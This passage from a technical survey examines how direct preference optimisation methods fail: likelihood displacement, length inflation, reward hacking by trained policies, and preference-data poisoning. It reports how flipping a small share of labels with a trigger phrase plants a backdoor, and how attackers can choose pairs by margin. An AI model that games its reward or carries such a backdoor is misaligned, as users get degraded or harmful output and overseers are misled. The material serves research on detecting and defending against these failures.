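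Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. This limits the benefit of pushing the policy's probability for that response towards zero. For a dataset with a single pair, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. With equal parts in the mixture, that fraction is one half.

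*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why DPO can improve a model's writing even as the chosen responses become less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, most tokens had a log-ratio between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One token at −10 divides the probability of the whole response by about 22,000. The policy may have stopped using one word in that position while the rest of its writing stays much the same.

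Adding a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses close to its original level reduced displacement. It also raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat quality, by over 20% in relative terms, and general benchmark scores by over 9%. However, the penalty uses the average probability per token, because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny and vary enormously with length. The chance of writing either response can still change when this average stays the same, so the penalty limits displacement but doesn't rule it out.

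### Longer answers

Some bad outputs are less obvious than compliance with a dangerous request. Rafailov and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Park and colleagues in which DPO policies wrote longer and longer responses during training but stopped improving after a certain point. The human preferences in the data slightly favoured longer responses, and DPO amplified this preference.

To measure the effect, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line relating each response's log-ratio to its length:

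log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] = γ·(length of y) + error

Length explained much more of the variation for the model with 1 billion parameters than for those with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It also explained more when a stronger penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. A policy that has little capacity, or that must stay close to the reference model, may therefore rely on simple features such as length.

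Some of this relationship would exist even in a policy with no bias toward long answers. On the policy's own samples, each token's expected log-ratio is a KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. This is never negative, so longer responses tend to have larger total log-ratios. The difference between model sizes is still informative, but the direct evidence of exploitation is that the responses get longer without getting better.

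Judges often prefer longer answers too, which makes this failure easy to miss. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) therefore relies mainly on win rates adjusted for length. It compares three versions of a training penalty on a Llama 3 model. The best version's raw win rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than the worst's, but its answers were about 6% longer, and the gap fell to 5.0 points after the adjustment.

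### How to look for bad output

The more samples a tester draws, the rarer the failures they can expect to find. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with a small probability p, a tester needs about 3/p independent samples.

| Failure rate | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

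Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each policy on 256 prompts. That is reasonable for estimating a win rate, but even 256 clean responses would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%.

Detecting whether training has increased a failure rate takes far more samples than finding a single failure. If the trained model fails 2% of the time and the reference model 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 samples from each to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

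The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Held-out prompts from the training dataset test whether a failure spreads to similar requests, as the fall in refusals did. Prompts on other subjects are also worth testing because the preference data don't directly constrain the policy's responses to them. A tester could also use CHES to concentrate on prompts whose two training responses were represented most similarly in the model, since displacement is most likely there.

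Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, each token's probability becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the next token has a 97% chance of being fine and a 3% chance of starting a bad answer. The chance of a bad start falls to 0.1% at T = 0.5 and rises to 9% at T = 1.5. Only sampling at T = 1 draws from the policy as the mathematics defines it. A developer who deploys a model at a lower temperature should test at that temperature, but a higher one can reveal rare failures with fewer samples. A higher temperature also makes the reference model's faults more common, so both models need the same setting.

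Testers can also directly compute the probability of responses they already know to be bad. This lets them detect increases far too small to find by sampling. When answers are one word long, as in the "No" and "Never" experiment, adding the probabilities of every form of "yes" gives nearly the total probability of the wrong answer.

For longer text, summing the probabilities of known bad responses gives only a lower bound on the probability of a bad response, because the policy may word the same bad answer differently. Tracking the probability of the opening words, such as those that begin a refusal, can work better, although a response that opens with a refusal can still go on to comply.

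### Is this just ordinary testing?

One could object that developers sample responses, count the bad ones and try difficult prompts with any language model, however it was trained. If a directly aligned policy writes something dangerous, the fault may lie in the pretrained model or the preference data, in which case we learn nothing about direct alignment from the result.

The objection is right about the sampling, but comparing the policy with two other models can narrow down the cause. One is the reference model, sampled on the same prompts at the same temperature. The other is a policy that learned from an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data.

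| Reference model | Policy trained from an explicit reward | Directly aligned policy | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | Inherited from before preference training |
| Rarely fails | Often fails | Often fails | The preference data, or preference training in general |
| Rarely fails | Rarely fails | Often fails | Direct alignment |

The comparison with the reference model should measure how likely each kind of failure is, not each exact wording. Preference training might make one dangerous answer less likely while making ten paraphrases of it more likely. That one answer would then have a negative implicit reward even though the policy had become more dangerous. Razin and colleagues' refusal rates avoid this problem because they count every refusal, however it is worded.

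Fisch and colleagues provide a good example of the comparison with an explicit reward. Their method, reward model distillation, first trains an explicit reward model r on the preference data. It then trains the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in r, by minimising

( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − [ r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) ] )²

The policy learns from fixed responses, as in DPO, but its target is a finite gap between two scores instead of a label that only shows which response won. Comparing this method with DPO therefore isolates the effect of the target better than comparing DPO with PPO, which also differ in whether the policy samples new responses during training.

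They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using deliberately biased data. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold judge and relabelled every pair of summaries. They then selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary was preferred in a set share of them, which they varied from 20% to 80%. All the reward models and policies started from the same small language model, PaLM 2 XS.

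When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, the gold judge scored summaries from every version of distillation higher than those from DPO or IPO. When it was preferred in more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best. That reward model was trained on the same biased data as the DPO policy, so DPO must have done worse at least partly because it trains directly on the labels.

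The version that usually did best on data favouring short summaries is less useful for attribution because it relies on knowing in advance that length is the problem. It used five reward models, each trained on a subset of the same data with a different length bias, and for each example the policy could follow the one it matched best.

Distillation removes the incentive to make the gap between paired responses infinite, but the policy can still move probability to responses outside the data. The loss still depends only on differences within pairs, so dividing both probabilities by ten doesn't change it. Fisch and colleagues' proof that distillation finds the right policy assumes that the training pairs cover every possible response, which no real dataset does.

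Adding a penalty to DPO for drifting away from the reference model's responses slowed the fall in the probability of the chosen responses, but the summaries were no better than those from distillation. Preventing displacement is evidently not enough to make the output good. However, the experiment measured average scores, and a policy could improve its average while still occasionally writing something terrible.

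On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the difference almost disappeared. A language model judge preferred the DPO policy's responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from a single reward model. In a direct comparison, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties. Any harm direct alignment did on those data was too small or too rare to show up in a win rate.

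## Robustness as the amount of training a policy survives

A ranking benchmark contains only the failures that someone thought to test for. Training can find others, because an optimiser reinforces whatever raises the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with explicit reward models. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from human preferences between stories. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Someone writing adversarial pairs for a benchmark would be unlikely to test for this.

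They also trained a policy to act as a counsellor, and the share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6 and ended at 3.37. The story score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 training pairs that targeted the bad habits they had found. A new policy trained against the repaired model also improved and then declined, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had nearly the same accuracy on the test set, 78.5% and 78.6%. A benchmark built from the old habits might have shown a great improvement, even though the new policy still declined.

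This is a reason to measure robustness dynamically, by training until judged quality peaks and falls and treating a later peak as a sign of greater robustness.

### The proxy and the gold judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set out the standard design for such experiments. Repeatedly asking people to judge a policy is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and compared the proxies' scores with the gold model's.

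They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let R(d) be the change in the gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β_fit·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β_fit·log d)

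Here α and β_fit are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues write β_fit as β, but it is unrelated to the coefficient β in DPO.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β_fit − 1). For example, with α = 1 and β_fit = 0.4, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. Lowering β_fit to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106. A small decrease in β_fit can therefore allow much more training before quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that β_fit fell smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they interpret this as a gain in robustness.

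The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence when trained against the same proxy. This supports the view that the position of this peak is a property of the reward model. In a directly aligned policy, we can't vary the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately, because one network is both.

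### Results without a proxy score

Direct alignment also leaves no useful proxy score to plot, because the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses only measures how far the policy has drifted. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plotted only judged quality against the square root of the KL divergence. GPT-4 Turbo was the gold judge and compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with those in the dataset.

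In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both labeled the training data and scored the results, so a gap between proxy and gold scores could only come from how the proxy had learned the labels. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the labels and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect differences between what people prefer and what GPT-4 prefers.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for 63 combinations in all. Each run lasted one epoch (one pass through the data) on 92,000 pairs, and they evaluated the final policy and four earlier checkpoints.

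With all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. When β was small enough to allow a large KL divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually reached their highest win rates after only a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept growing.

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst, drifting much further than the larger models at the same β and starting to decline almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO generally drifted and declined less. The largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

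Individual points on these curves are noisy. With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the best of five equally good checkpoints would on average appear 3 or 4 points better than it is. A flat curve can therefore seem to peak and fall. However, noise alone would put the peak at a random checkpoint, and most of the runs with small β peaked early, so the pattern across runs is more convincing than any single curve.

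Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to the win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well. That is essentially the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, so the good fit doesn't show that direct alignment degrades in the same way as reinforcement learning. The formula must also fail eventually, because it falls without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

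Two further results help to rule out simple explanations. First, the win rate also rose and then fell when plotted against the drop in the chosen responses' average log-ratio on held-out data. Some drop accompanied improvement, so a fall in the probability of chosen responses is not by itself a sign that training has gone too far. Second, adding a penalty for long answers to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so longer answers can't be the whole cause.

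Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a newer model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's dialogue data. All of these models are small by current standards. Baldo and colleagues found the pattern in a much newer model, but they used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward, so their experiments don't show how a directly aligned model of that size would behave.

### Steps, epochs or KL divergence

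To say that one policy survives longer than another, we have to choose how to measure the amount of training. Training steps are the easiest to count, but the learning rate determines how far the policy moves at each step. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so √KL grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The invented example below assumes that √KL is exactly proportional to the number of steps, and that halving the learning rate halves its growth per step.

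| Run | Growth in √KL per step | KL divergence at peak | Steps to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.02 | 16 | 200 |
| Method Q | 0.01 | 9 | 300 |
| Method P, half the learning rate | 0.01 | 16 | 400 |

At the original learning rate, P survives more training than Q when training is measured by KL divergence, but less when it is measured in steps. When P's learning rate is halved, P survives more by both measures.

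Counting in epochs makes the result depend on batch size, the number of pairs used in each step. With 25,600 training pairs and batches of 128, an epoch takes 200 steps, so P peaks after 1 epoch and Q after 1.5. If Q still peaked at 300 steps with batches of 64, it would peak after 0.75 of an epoch. Q would then survive more steps than P but fewer epochs.

The coefficient β also matters, because a pair keeps influencing the policy for much longer when β is small. DPO weights each pair by σ(−u), where u is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. This weight falls to 12% at u = 2, which is a log-ratio difference of 20 when β = 0.1 and 200 when β = 0.01. The ranking of two methods can therefore reverse when β changes, because a method that would eventually decline may not reach that point within one epoch.

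Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO reached lower KL divergences than the other losses at the same β, so some of its apparent robustness may mean only that it had moved less from the reference policy by the end of the epoch. The nearly flat curve of the largest IPO model shows that it survived the drift it underwent, but doesn't show what would happen at the distances DPO reached.

KL divergence avoids these problems, but it can be large for a harmless change and small for a dangerous one. Suppose that a policy starts every reply with a harmless phrase that the reference model used 1% of the time, and otherwise writes as before. This adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence. If the policy instead raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, this adds only about 0.08, less than a fiftieth as much.

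Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL divergence without affecting either the gold score or the proxy score, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour a great deal. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, and concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike. This plot is unavailable for direct alignment, so a fair comparison should report the number of steps, the learning rate, β and the KL divergence together.

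### Repeated pairs, new pairs and a frozen reward

Researchers can extend training in several ways, and each one tests something different.

| Further optimisation | Training pairs | Implicit reward | What a decline suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More epochs | The same ones again | Changes at every step | Memorisation, or drift towards responses outside the data |
| Self-labelled rounds | New responses in each round | Fixed while it labels, then replaced | Labelling errors that training reinforces |
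| Sharpening | None | Frozen throughout | Responses that the frozen reward overrates |

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the first two approaches in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They took two policies already trained with DPO on the UltraFeedback chat data and trained each for two more rounds of 300 steps. Some runs reused about 10,000 of the original pairs. Their own method, DICE, has the policy write 16 responses to each prompt and uses the policy's implicit reward to pick the best and worst as a new pair. DICE subtracts a length penalty from the reward and can mix in some of the original pairs.

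The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

| Policy and further training | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7b-beta, original pairs | 12.7% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Zephyr-7b-beta, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO, original pairs | 18.2% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

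On the original pairs, the Zephyr policy collapsed in the second round, while the Llama policy kept improving slightly. The Zephyr policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions, fell from 14.1% after the first round to 1.9% after the second. Updating the reference model between rounds did not prevent the collapse. With DICE, the same policy improved in both rounds. Whether a policy "survives two more rounds of training" can therefore depend on the pairs. The two base models are harder to compare, because Chen and colleagues tuned β separately for each model and method.

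Chen and colleagues report no continued improvement from DICE beyond three rounds. Its performance also depended on the length penalty. Without the penalty, the chosen responses in the pairs labeled by the implicit reward averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. One round of training on these pairs, with no original pairs mixed in, gave the Zephyr policy a win rate of 13.3%, compared with 18.9% when the penalty was included.

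The implicit reward nevertheless labelled its own policy's responses fairly well. Its labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. A small trial by Lin and colleagues favoured labels from an explicit reward model, so it is still unclear which labels are better.

In an idealised case, a self-labelled round is the same as sharpening. Suppose that labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the current implicit reward, and that DPO fits them exactly with the same β and the current policy as the new reference. The next policy must then satisfy

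π_next(y|x)/π(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

so π_next is proportional to π²/π_ref. This is the formula for sharpening at λ = 2. If the next round computes its reward from the two latest policies, as DICE does, the result is λ = 3, and each further round adds 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the first such round would take the policy just past its peak, and the second would leave it worse than the reference model.

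DICE differs from this ideal in ways that probably help. Its policy writes new responses in each round, its labels record only which response won, and the length penalty and original pairs correct some of the reward's errors. So its good results don't show that the policy's uncorrected implicit reward would withstand the same amount of optimisation.

Sharpening puts the most direct pressure on a frozen reward. In practice it works on logits, the scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. Liu and colleagues multiply the policy's logits by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, then add the two. In a test with an obviously flawed reward, they used PPO to train a small summarisation model with a reward that depended only on length. As λ increased, the length reward rose and the summaries got worse. The same happened when they retrained the model with weaker penalties.

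That policy learned from an explicit reward, so the experiment supports the claim that sharpening can expose a bad reward more strongly than the claim that DPO policies have one. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes how to make the change permanent by training a single model to match the sharpened token probabilities, and it also repeats the procedure. If the reference model stayed the same and each match were perfect, two passes at λ = 1.5 would be equivalent to one pass at λ = 2.25.

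### Is the decline just overfitting?

Most of these experiments have no adversary. One could object that the policy is simply overfitting, as any model may when it trains too long on limited data, and that calling this a lack of robustness adds nothing.

The objection fits the Zephyr policy's collapse well. Chen and colleagues reused pairs the policy had already trained on, and they suggest overfitting and stale data as possible causes. Explicit reward models can tolerate more repetition. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one, the gold score after optimisation did not change, while four times as much new data improved it substantially.

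Overfitting explains Rafailov and colleagues' results less well. Many of their policies began to decline before finishing a single epoch, so they could hardly have been memorising pairs through repetition. The policies' loss on the preference data also had little relation to how well they wrote, whereas ordinary overfitting should raise the loss on held-out pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest another mechanism, based on treating a policy's logits as estimates of future reward. The estimate for each token depends on the estimates for every token that could follow it, including tokens that never appear there in the data. They combine these estimates, written Q, as

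β·log( Σ exp(Q/β) )

When β is small, this is close to the largest Q in the sum. One overestimate for an unseen token can then raise the estimates for all the tokens leading up to it. This would explain why the decline is faster when β is small, but the experiments did not test the mechanism separately.

A decline caused by overfitting can still matter, because users get worse answers whatever the cause. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Here the measure is performance on a finite sample of data.

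Ordinary training can't substitute for a determined attacker. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture a policy that actively manipulates its reward. Even with explicit rewards, Bukharin and colleagues' purpose-built attack fooled reward models far more often than prolonged ordinary training did. A late peak is therefore evidence that a policy tolerates more training, but only weak evidence that it would resist a targeted search.

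### How much depends on the judge

With a different gold judge, the peak could appear somewhere else or not at all. Baldo and colleagues checked for this by having three language models rate the same counselling conversations.

| Judge | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 |

Scores from all three judges fell by at least 0.3 points, so the result is unlikely to come from one judge's bias, although language models could still share a blind spot that people don't have.

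Chen and colleagues' results show that whether a policy appears to have passed its peak can depend on whether its win rate is adjusted for length. In one of their comparisons, the Zephyr policy labelled new pairs by following a written prompt to rate its own answers. Between the first and second rounds, its length-adjusted win rate fell from 15.4% to 14.1%, while its raw win rate rose from 17.8% to 17.9%. Both win rates came from the same judge and differed only in how they treated length.

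A gold reward model like Gao and colleagues' makes the judge consistent with the training labels, but it can't reveal mistakes in those labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Their gold and proxy models may also make similar mistakes, which would hide some of the proxy's failures.

### Whether delaying the decline makes the reward more robust

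Some methods are designed to delay the decline. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed one for direct alignment, called χ²-regularised preference optimisation. It supplements the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which is the average of (z − 1)² over the reference model's responses, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Squaring penalises very large increases in probability much more heavily.

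With suitable weights on the two penalties, the reward takes the form

r(x,y) = β·(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where DPO would have β·log z. Under DPO, making a response 100 times more likely than before takes a reward increase of about 4.6β. Here it takes about 104β.

The example with responses A, B and C shows what difference this makes. Suppose someone freezes its implicit reward and optimises it under each kind of penalty, weakening the penalties by a factor of λ. (These are exact solutions for the invented example and not experimental results.)

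| λ | Probability of C, KL only | Average mark, KL only | Probability of C, KL and χ² | Average mark, KL and χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.84 | 2% | 0.82 |
| 6 | 82% | 0.17 | 6% | 0.90 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 18% | 0.82 |
| 60 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 53% | 0.47 |

C, the bad response, overtakes A at about λ = 4.3 with the KL penalty alone and at about λ = 56 with both the KL and χ² penalties. By this measure, adding the χ² penalty lets the policy survive about 13 times as much optimisation. The average mark also reaches a higher peak, because the policy has time to move from B to A before C takes over.

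The reward is the same in both cases, though, and it still ranks only one of the three pairs correctly. An attacker who searches for the highest-scoring response will find C under either penalty. Changing the formula for the implicit reward doesn't change the ranking for any given policy and reference model either, because z + log z increases whenever log z does. A policy trained with the new loss might learn better rankings, but a later peak would not prove that it had.

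The χ² term also discourages the chosen and rejected responses from becoming less likely together. Suppose their probability ratios are 1.2 and 0.5. Dividing both by ten leaves DPO's loss unchanged, but it lowers the difference in z + log z from 1.58 to 0.95, which raises the new loss. This effect weakens as the ratios approach zero, and a policy can still lower the loss by making the rejected response even less likely.

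Baldo and colleagues delayed the decline without changing the reward model. Every five steps, a language model looked for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage and wrote penalties for them, which a judge then applied to the policy's responses. The final counselling score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. The reward model still had all its old weaknesses, so the longer survival was a property of the whole training set-up, and reusing the reward model without the penalties would give none of the protection.

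## Robustness to corrupted preference data

The tests described so far take the preference data as given. But developers often outsource the labelling, and some labellers may be careless or hostile. The dataset is arguably the right place to look for a directly aligned policy's adversary, because the developer chooses the starting model, the loss and β, so an outsider can shape the implicit reward only through the preference pairs. The developer also can't inspect that reward before it takes effect, whereas they could test an explicit reward model and discard it before training any policy on it.

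A developer can still test a DPO policy before releasing it, which partly makes up for having no separate reward model to inspect. An explicit reward model trained on poisoned pairs might also pass its tests if it gives wrong scores only on unusual prompts.

### Flipped labels and inserted pairs

The mildest threat is random flips, which reverse the labels of randomly chosen pairs and represent honest mistakes. In targeted flips, an attacker chooses which labels to reverse. Other attackers insert new pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that flipping is more restricted than inserting because the attacker must work with a fixed set of comparisons. It also cites a theoretical result that an attacker may have to insert many pairs to mislead the training.

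Flips can also create a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger phrase to the prompts of the flipped pairs, so that the policy misbehaves only when the phrase appears.

Robustness here means that the trained policy changes little as the corrupted share of the data, ε, grows. Researchers measure the change with metrics such as ranking accuracy on clean pairs, win rates, and KL divergence from the policy that clean data would have produced. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests DPO and several other losses under the same attack, using a judge to decide which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless.

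### How one flipped pair moves the policy

Let u be the implicit reward of the better response minus that of the worse one. Let d be the gradient of log π(better) − log π(worse), which is the direction in parameter space that most favours the better response. Up to the learning rate, one DPO step on the pair changes the parameters by

+β·(1 − σ(u))·d if the label is correct

−β·σ(u)·d if the label is reversed

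The two differ by β·d for every u. The table leaves out β and d to show only the strength of each push.

| Lead of the better response, u | Push from a correct label | Opposite push from a reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

Giving the most weight to misranked pairs helps when the labels are correct. But a mislabeled pair gains weight as the policy learns to rank its two responses correctly, so it keeps its influence even when the policy ranks them correctly by a wide margin. An explicit reward model trained with the same logistic loss has the same problem.

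Correct labels can still outweigh wrong ones. If the same comparison appears many times and a share ε of its labels is reversed, the pushes balance at

u = log( (1 − ε)/ε )

The better response's lead is 2.2 with 10% of labels reversed, 0.85 with 30%, and zero with 50%. Random flips therefore shrink the lead but reverse it only when more than half the labels are wrong.

### Poisoning DPO and PPO

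The table of pushes suggests that an attacker should flip the pairs that a well-trained policy would rank most confidently. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using 7-billion-parameter models and about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They compared backdoors made from randomly chosen pairs with those made from the pairs that a cleanly trained DPO policy ranked correctly by the widest margin. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5, and the table below gives its average ratings for Llama 2 7B after five epochs.

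| Share of pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

Flipping 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, did as much harm as flipping 4% at random. The attack also worked better with more epochs and with a smaller β.

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% figure for DPO with an earlier study of PPO, in which a backdoor required poisoning about 4% of the data. The two studies were not matched experiments, and DPO also needed about 4% when the pairs were random, so the figures don't show that DPO is eight times as fragile. However, choosing pairs by their reward gap had not helped the attack on PPO, which suggests that careful selection helps an attacker more against DPO. Only a matched experiment could confirm this. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) compares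 the vulnerability of the two methods in theory.

The selected attack requires a cleanly trained copy of the model, and the most damaging pairs differ between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. Without a trigger phrase, the attack required flipping far more pairs. Flipping 25% of them by margin had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

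### Making wrong pairs fade

An influence function measures how fast the trained parameters change when a tiny share of the data is corrupted. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) calculates it for DPO and several variants. The influence is proportional to the average gradient of the flipped pairs at the clean solution, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. A loss is redescending if this influence returns to zero as a flipped pair becomes more extreme. DPO's influence stays bounded but levels off above zero, just as the push in the table approaches 1. IPO's influence grows without limit because IPO squares the error.

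Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, is redescending. If m is the lead of the response labelled as better, then m = u for a correct label and m = −u for a flipped one. Hölder-DPO multiplies the influence that a flipped pair has in DPO by σ(m)^γ, where they usually set γ to 2. For a flipped pair with u = 5, this reduces the influence from 0.993 to about 0.00004.

The guarantee assumes that the policy can represent the true preferences exactly, that its gradients are bounded, and that the clean policy assigns the flipped labels almost zero probability. The last assumption excludes an attacker who flips labels on pairs where the two responses are almost equally preferred. The influence function is also a first-order approximation around clean data, so it can't guarantee that a policy trained from scratch on heavily corrupted data will reach the clean solution.

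Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on a multilingual chat dataset with 40% of the labels reversed at random. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for DPO. On a 12-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 64.7% and 60.2%.

The method also estimates the share of wrong labels, which was about 25% in Anthropic's dialogue data. Removing the pairs it flagged improved every method tested. However, the estimate depends on γ. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels reversed, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2 and 44% at γ = 8, so the 25% figure is only a rough guide.

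### Dr. DPO and the wrong majority

An older method, Dr. DPO, also reduces the weight of pairs that look wrong. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced it in 2024 with the loss

−β′·log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

where β′ is a new setting with a default of 1. Compared with DPO, this multiplies each pair's push by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity over the dataset. The multiplier goes to zero for a confidently wrong pair. Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that are not redescending, but this direct calculation gives the opposite answer.

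Dr. DPO's own guarantee is also doubtful. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* states that if the correctly labelled data are close enough to the observed data, the loss on them is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Suppose the observed labels are already correct, and half the pairs have a DPO loss of 0.1 and the other half 1.0. The average loss is 0.55, but the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.45. This gap doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so the bound can't hold in general as stated.

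The experiments are more encouraging. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, randomly reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's ranking accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2% and Dr. DPO's from 66.2% to 58.8%. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Adding that many wrong labels seems unlikely to improve a policy's writing, so part of that rise may be noise.

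Discounting pairs that look wrong works only if the policy can tell which pairs are actually wrong. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, an attacker flipped enough labels that the bad response C beat A 22 times and lost to it 20 times. The exact solutions for that comparison follow.

| Loss | C's lead over A in implicit reward |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.095 |
| rDPO, assuming that 30% of labels are flipped | 0.24 |
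| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Grows without limit |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Grows without limit |

The rDPO method from *Provably Robust DPO* corrects each pair's loss so that random flips at a known rate cancel out on average. Here the correction more than doubles C's lead. Dr. DPO maximises a quantity to which the 42 comparisons contribute 22·σ(v) + 20·σ(−v), where v is C's lead. This sum equals 20 + 2·σ(v), so it keeps rising as v grows, and the method treats the 20 honest labels as the mistakes. A loss that favours the majority helps when errors are in the minority on every subject, but it does harm if an attacker can make them the majority on one.

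### Distrusting uncertain labels

DPO-PRO, the method in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trusts the prompts and responses and considers the worst case for the labels only. In place of a yes-or-no label it uses an estimated probability q that the first response is better, which a developer could get by asking a language model judge several times. An imaginary adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies

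(p − q)² / ( q(1 − q) ) ≤ ρ

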